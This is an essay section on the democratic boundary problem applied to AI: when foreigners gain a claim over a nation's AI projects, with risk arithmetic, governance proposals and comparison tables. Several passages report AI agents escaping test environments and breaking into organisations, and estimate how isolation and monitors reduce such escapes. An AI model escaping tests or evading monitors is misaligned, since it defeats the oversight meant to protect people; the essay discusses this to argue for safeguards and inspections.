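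By this reasoning, a Danish town that wants a chatbot for its library must let Peruvians vote on it, because the town could have sent them the money instead. Goodin thinks the extra voters would do no harm. If people vote according to their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out.

Lagerspetz considers a vote among 1,000 people who have a stake in a decision and a million who have none. Even if the million vote by coin toss, the typical gap between their two sides is about 1,000 votes (the square root of a million), so they would overturn a unanimous vote of the 1,000 about one time in six. Lagerspetz's main objection is that real people do not vote at random, because they have "nosy" preferences about how others live. If only 1% of the million disapproved of chatbots in libraries, 10,000 opponents would outvote the 1,000 people who use the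 library.

Goodin has since described a more workable arrangement in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). A tier of government above the state would decide only matters that affect people across borders, and local voters would decide purely local ones. The division would depend on how often, deeply, widely and certainly people affect one another. Denmark would then still decide about the library, even though the money could have gone to Peru.

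No tier of government has an electorate drawn from everyone a training run might affect, and Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, gives a reason to be careful about building one. Democracy needs voters who have equal rights and enough solidarity to listen to one another, and Song argues that states are the main place where people have both. An electorate that crossed borders in this way would have neither at first. Goodin can reply that smaller countries have merged into larger ones and kept their local governments, but those mergers took a long time, and AI developers release new models every few months.

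### Important interests

In another chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, Mark Warren argues that people have a claim to a say in a decision only when it affects their essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives. These interests include food, education and security, but not seeing a popular film. The claim is stronger when more is at stake, and people can exercise it without a vote, for example by going to court or through an advocacy group. Patients whose hospital loses its computers therefore have a stronger claim than readers who dislike foreign novels written by AI.

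A decision can affect someone's most important interests without giving them a right to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who want to marry the same woman. Her choice will shape all their lives, yet none of them may demand a vote on it. Similarly, a contact centre that loses its largest customer to a chatbot may not demand a vote on the customer's decision.

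David Miller answered Goodin in *Democracy's Domain* (2009). In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), Miller points out that job candidates do not sit on the selection committee and that companies bidding for a public contract do not help to award it, however much they have at stake. In general, people can demand only that whoever decides gives their interests due consideration, which may mean consulting them and occasionally giving them a seat.

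Miller thinks people have a stronger claim to a vote when a government subjects them to its laws, because laws backed by force shape what they can do with their lives. Some AI laws apply to people abroad, such as the European Union's AI Act, which covers certain foreign developers if people in the EU use their systems' output. Miller would rather have states narrow the reach of such laws, except in self-defence, than give a vote to everyone the laws cover.

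Due consideration is a modest demand, and it protects people poorly if nobody checks. A government could add a paragraph about foreign hospitals to its impact assessment and carry on as before. That might be enough for a foreign company that has to change suppliers, but a hospital that may lose its computers needs more protection.

### Significant harm

On Ben Saunders's account, a majority can make a minority help pay for, say, a power line to a new data centre, because the minority belongs to the same system and may win a later vote. That reason doesn't apply to outsiders, who have no later vote to win. Saunders (2008), in *GPTW*, concludes that a people acting together is like an individual under Mill's principle. It can run its own affairs as it likes, but it may not injure others, and if it does, it presumably owes them compensation.

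Goodin regards compensation as a poor substitute for a vote, while Saunders considers it the ideal. Saunders argues that people are entitled to protection against certain injuries, not to a say in everything a neighbour does. The published version of Saunders's argument, *Defining the demos*, allows that outsiders may need votes if a country cannot avoid injuring them. Saunders seems right about most AI harms, since a hospital in Nairobi needs working computers more than a vote in California.

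The difficulty is defining harm. Lagerspetz wants to exclude trivial harms and the distress of busybodies from the definition without telling people what is good for them. Losses from competition are another hard case. Saunders argues in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms* that Mill counted them as harms and opposed interference mainly because he thought it was bad policy.

A country can also have a complaint before it suffers any harm. Suppose a foreign company's AI schedules every ambulance in a small country, and the company's home government can order it to stop. The government never gives the order, but the small country's ministers still hesitate to vote against that government at the United Nations. Fung and Gray describe a chapter by Sean Gray that bases democratic claims on power of this kind, whether or not anyone has used it. Saunders could answer that the threat is itself a harm, but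 then "harm" covers much of what Warren calls an essential interest.

### Effects that a country cannot refuse

The reason to ask whether a country can refuse an effect is that the receiving country makes choices too. If Brazil's regulator tests and licenses a foreign diagnostic model that later misreads some scans, the harm may be serious. The seller owes Brazil honesty about the model's faults, and perhaps damages. But Brazil decided to let the model in, so the harm doesn't entitle it to a say in whether the other country may build such models.

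An effect that other countries cannot refuse limits what a nation may do only if it is serious, because some such effects hardly matter. If a Korean laboratory announces that its AI has beaten the French at judging wine, the French government cannot stop the news from hurting national pride. The carbon dioxide from a single chatbot answer also reaches every country.

A country can decline an offer without paying for defenses, but keeping out attacks costs money. Hospitals can stop many AI-assisted attacks by updating their software, though a hospital's failure to update doesn't excuse the attacker, just as a weak lock doesn't excuse a burglar. If a model released abroad makes 5,000 hospitals each spend an extra $100,000 a year on security, they pay $500 million a year even if no attack succeeds.

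The harm line and the refusal line work better together. Outsiders have a claim to have a project changed or stopped if it causes serious harm, or a real risk of it, that their country cannot keep out without giving up too much. Lesser effects can justify compensation or a hearing. The ambulance case remains awkward because the small country could have refused the system at the start but cannot once its ambulances depend on it. It would be fairest to judge the country's position at the time of the threat, and to expect a government to avoid such dependence while it still can.

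### Does a small chance of disaster count?

Suppose a training run has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster in Kenya, and no disaster happens. No Kenyan is worse off, so it may seem that nobody has a complaint. The test ban treaty worked in roughly this way, since it banned debris from crossing a border, but not the risk that it might. Goodin's wording has a similar gap, because it includes people whom a decision will "probably" affect, and a Kenyan facing odds of one in 10,000 will probably be unharmed.

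If people in other countries can complain only after they have been harmed, the complaint comes too late. They may be dead, and no country could pay for a large enough disaster. A nation can wrong them by putting them at risk, just as someone who stores explosives in a terraced house wrongs the neighbours before anything explodes.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, but this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone gains from roads, and the same rules apply to all drivers. An American training run does not put Kenyans in this position. Kenya has no frontier models that endanger Americans and no say over American precautions. Kenyans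 may benefit from the model, but nothing guarantees that they will.

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, which drafts rules for states, defined the risk of significant cross-border harm to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. This is consistent with comparing risks by expected harm, since a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 100.

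Small risks add up. Suppose 50 developers each run a one-in-1,000 risk of disaster every year. Each can truthfully call its own risk small, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A country like Kenya is exposed to all 50 risks, so a rule that excuses each one separately could leave it in great danger.

If every conceivable risk to other countries counted, no country could build anything, because even a hospital model might help a future tyrant through some chain of accidents. Those who object to a country's AI development should therefore be able to describe how it would cause harm and give some evidence that it could. There is good evidence for break-ins by AI agents, which broke into several organisations in 2026, but the evidence for a worldwide catastrophe is too thin to estimate how likely one is. Because developers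 create that risk and know most about their models, the lack of evidence is a reason to demand precautions and better evidence from them.

### Do benefits cancel the complaint?

Fung and Gray begin with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate, but others get worse storms, and one of the harmed countries sends soldiers. Publishing a powerful AI model could also help many people abroad and harm others.

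Suppose such a release saves 10 million foreigners $100 each and helps criminals defraud 10,000 others of $20,000 each. Foreigners as a group gain $1 billion and lose $200 million. Many economists would call this an improvement, because the winners could compensate the losers and still be $800 million better off. But the savings go to other people, so the fraud victims still have a complaint until somebody actually pays them, and few criminals can be traced.

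Benefits count for more when they go to the people who bear the harm, but even then they may not justify it. In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagined a rich man who drops gold bars worth $5 million each from a plane onto a neighbouring island. One bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps a bar and may be glad on balance, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man is still responsible for the injury, because the islander never agreed to it. A rescuer who breaks someone's arm while pulling them from a fire is different, because the rescue prevents a worse injury. The rescuer's excuse could apply to an AI project needed to stop a pandemic, but hardly to one that only made foreigners richer.

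If a country keeps a useful medical model to itself, Goodin's puzzle implies that patients abroad should have a say in that decision, because one of the options would have helped them. Lagerspetz thinks only harms can create a right to take part. On that view, the patients cannot complain that secrecy harms them. A rich country may still have a duty to help them because they are poor and ill, but it would have that duty even without an AI industry.

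### Projects with mixed effects

Most large projects have some effects at home and some abroad. Miller points out that when the people who decide are not the same as the people affected, one remedy is to change the electorate and another is to change what the decision-making body may decide. Oxford City Council, for instance, decides about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services there. Similarly, a government could keep full control over how its doctors use AI but accept international limits on publishing models that help attackers.

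A project can remain a nation's own affair if it can go ahead without the effect that crosses the border. Suppose a country uses 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train a hospital model. At 430 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the average for data centres, that releases 4,300 tonnes. At $100 a tonne, the damage comes to $430,000, nearly all of it abroad. The government can buy cleaner power or pay for the damage. Foreigners would then have no reason to object to the model or to how doctors use it.

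Publishing a model's weights is harder to divide, because a clinic and a criminal can use the same file. If no change to the file or the terms of release would remove the danger, the outsiders' claim covers the whole release, but not everything the developer does. The company could still sell supervised access to the same model, and the clinic would keep most of the benefit.

A government might try to protect a dangerous project by attaching it to a harmless one. If it trains a cyberweapon and a cancer model in the same data centre, the benefit to cancer patients does not make the cyberweapon an internal matter. The test is whether the government could have built the cancer model without the cyberweapon.

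### Where international cooperation pays

Governments also have to decide which parts of AI policy are worth handling together. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, compared nine areas using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- Cross-border externalities, where one country's AI affects people in another.
- Regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to escape strict rules.
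- Uneven governance capacity, where some governments lack the staff or skills to regulate AI.
- Interoperability, where products and safety measures work better if countries use compatible standards.

They found strong benefits from international governance in five areas, and lower or mixed benefits in four.

| Area of policy | What it covers | Benefits of international governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
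| Compute-provider oversight | Companies that rent out computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Tracing where an image, recording or text came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting reports of accidents and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Developers' procedures for finding and reducing dangers | Strong |
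| Data privacy | Use of personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Tracing where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who can obtain advanced chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of particular groups | Lower or mixed |

Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* suggests leaving the four weaker areas to national governments or to lighter coordination.

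Dennis and colleagues ask where countries benefit from cooperating, not which countries have grounds for complaint. Only one of their factors, cross-border externalities, concerns harm to outsiders. Two countries may both gain from a common label for AI-made images even if neither has wronged the other. A country that cannot buy advanced chips may have a serious grievance even though the benefits of cooperating in that area are mixed. The table therefore cannot show which decisions a nation may make alone.

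Cooperation also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the same four problems but adds that coordination limits sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can take years of negotiation. If ten countries try ten ways of regulating AI in schools, they can learn from each other's mistakes, which is a good argument for national choice where those mistakes affect only the country that makes them.

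An earlier, narrower proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), concentrated on civilian frontier models capable enough to endanger public safety. An international organisation would check whether each country's regulation met minimum standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. National regulators would still deal with the companies. Countries in the scheme would refuse imports made with AI from countries that failed the check, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips.

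This scope comes close to a line based on serious harm that others cannot refuse, with one large exception. Trager and colleagues leave out military and intelligence systems because they expect arms control to be slower and harder, although people abroad have at least as much to fear from those systems. The penalty could also fall on unrelated companies, because the organisation would certify whole countries. A manufacturer of harmless medical scanners could lose its export markets if a frontier developer in the same country escaped proper oversight. That gives the manufacturer a reason to press for better regulation, but it is hard on a company with no control over the developer.

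More recent proposals give more detail on testing, inspection and response. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, combines national regulation with an international agency that would first evaluate frontier models and later try out data centre inspections. A separate agreement would register advanced chips. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends a common scale of AI risks, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents, and joint investigations of misuse. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, look for thresholds to identify incidents that one country cannot contain alone.

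Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks national interests and bad timing make it almost impossible to agree on meaningful rules in advance, and would focus on responding well once powerful systems are in use. That prediction may be fair, but the hospital in Nairobi has the same reason to object to an attack whether or not any organisation exists to hear its complaint. Leicht's approach also works better for harms that people can repair than for harms they cannot reverse.

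### Four projects compared

Four hypothetical projects make the differences between the lines easier to see. A city buys facial recognition from a domestic company to search for suspects, and neither the city nor the company sells it abroad. A health ministry adapts an existing open-weight model to its patients' records and uses it only in its hospitals. A company has trained a new frontier model and is testing it as an agent, but has not released it. Another company publishes the weights of a frontier model that is better at cyberattacks than any open model so far.

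| Project | How effects leave the country | Seriousness abroad | Likelihood | Can others refuse or reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City facial recognition | Cameras record visitors; the supplier may export later | Slight for most visitors; grave if police use it against exiles' families | Recording is certain; the rest depends on later decisions | Visitors can stay away and governments can decline to buy; exiles cannot protect their families |
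| National hospital model | Emissions and demand for chips | Very small | Certain | Nobody can refuse the emissions, but the country can pay for the damage |
| Unreleased frontier training run | Agents escape during tests; spies steal the weights; rivals hurry | From break-ins to a possible catastrophe | Break-ins have happened several times; nobody can yet estimate the chance of catastrophe | No; owners can repair many break-ins, but nobody can recover every stolen copy |
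| Open-weight frontier release | Anyone can download the model, including attackers | Attacks on hospitals and companies; possibly help with biological weapons; also large benefits | Some misuse is very likely; mass deaths are much less so | Governments can decline to use the model but cannot refuse attacks, and nobody can recall the weights |

The next table gives the verdicts. "Own affair" means that the line gives outsiders no claim over the decision.

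| Project | Any effect | Important interests | Significant harm | Cannot refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City facial recognition | Outsiders have a claim, because cameras record visitors | Own affair, unless police use it against exiles | Own affair, with the same exception | Own affair, with the same exception |
| National hospital model | Outsiders have a claim, because of the emissions | Own affair | Own affair | Outsiders have a claim, though over very little |
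| Unreleased frontier training run | Outsiders have a claim | Outsiders have a claim, because security is at stake | Outsiders have a claim, mostly because of the risk | Outsiders have a claim |
| Open-weight frontier release | Outsiders have a claim | Outsiders have a claim | Outsiders have a claim | Outsiders have a claim, because of the attacks |

Outsiders have a claim over both frontier projects under all four lines, so the choice of line matters less for those projects than one might expect. The lines give different results for the two domestic projects. Counting every effect would give foreigners a say in decisions about hospital software, and so would counting every effect they cannot refuse, however small. That is a good reason to reject both lines in their simple form.

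The conclusion about facial recognition covers only the claims foreigners can make on their own behalf. It doesn't address the human rights complaints of any peaceful critics the city arrests.

The training run is the more doubtful of the two frontier cases. Much of the complaint is about risk, and a government that rejects Hansson's argument could admit that it owes something for break-ins and deny the rest. Most of the doubt about the open-weight release is over how much difference it makes. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, another one adds little to the danger, and the developer has a much better defence. The first company to publish a model at a new level of ability can't use that defence. It also can't excuse itself by saying that somebody else would have done the same in six months, because hospitals could have used those months to fix their software.

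### Safeguards that change the verdict

The company that trains the frontier model can do the most to reduce its own risk. It can test agents on computers with no internet connection, monitor them while they work, and guard the weights. Suppose it runs 1,000 dangerous tests a year, mistakenly leaves one in 100 connected, and uses a monitor that misses one escape in 20. If agents try to escape whenever they can, about ten a year would get out with isolation alone. Adding the monitor would cut that to one every two years, if the two safeguards fail independently. They may not, since OpenAI's agents escaped from tests on which the company wasn't running its current monitors, so both safeguards failed in the same badly prepared test.

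People abroad also need a way to know that the safeguards exist. A developer's assurance is weak evidence, since several companies learned of their own incidents months late. Inspections of the kind Belfield proposes would give other governments better evidence. If inspectors confirmed that the agents were isolated and the weights secure, most of the remaining effects abroad would be emissions, demand for chips and the reactions of rivals. The run would then be much closer to a domestic matter. That would change when the company's staff connected the finished model to the internet, so the inspections would also have to cover the company's internal use of the model.

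Safeguards for an open-weight release have to work before publication, because none is reliable afterwards. The developer could give the model to defenders first and publish it once they had fixed the flaws it found, or wait until existing open models were as capable. It could also remove dangerous biology material from the training data, though users might be able to train some of it back in. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* recommends that Britain offer open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certificates, because harm from an open model is harder to trace back to its developer. These evaluations protect people only if developers withhold the models that fail them.

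Quite small changes could make the two domestic projects other countries' business. The health ministry might let its model order supplies by itself over the internet, where a mistake could affect a foreign company's computers. The city might let its supplier keep the footage to train a product for export, or let the security service search it for the relatives of exiles. The contract can require the supplier to delete the footage, and the law can require a court order for each search, but a government that wants to find exiles' families is unlikely to let such a law stop it.
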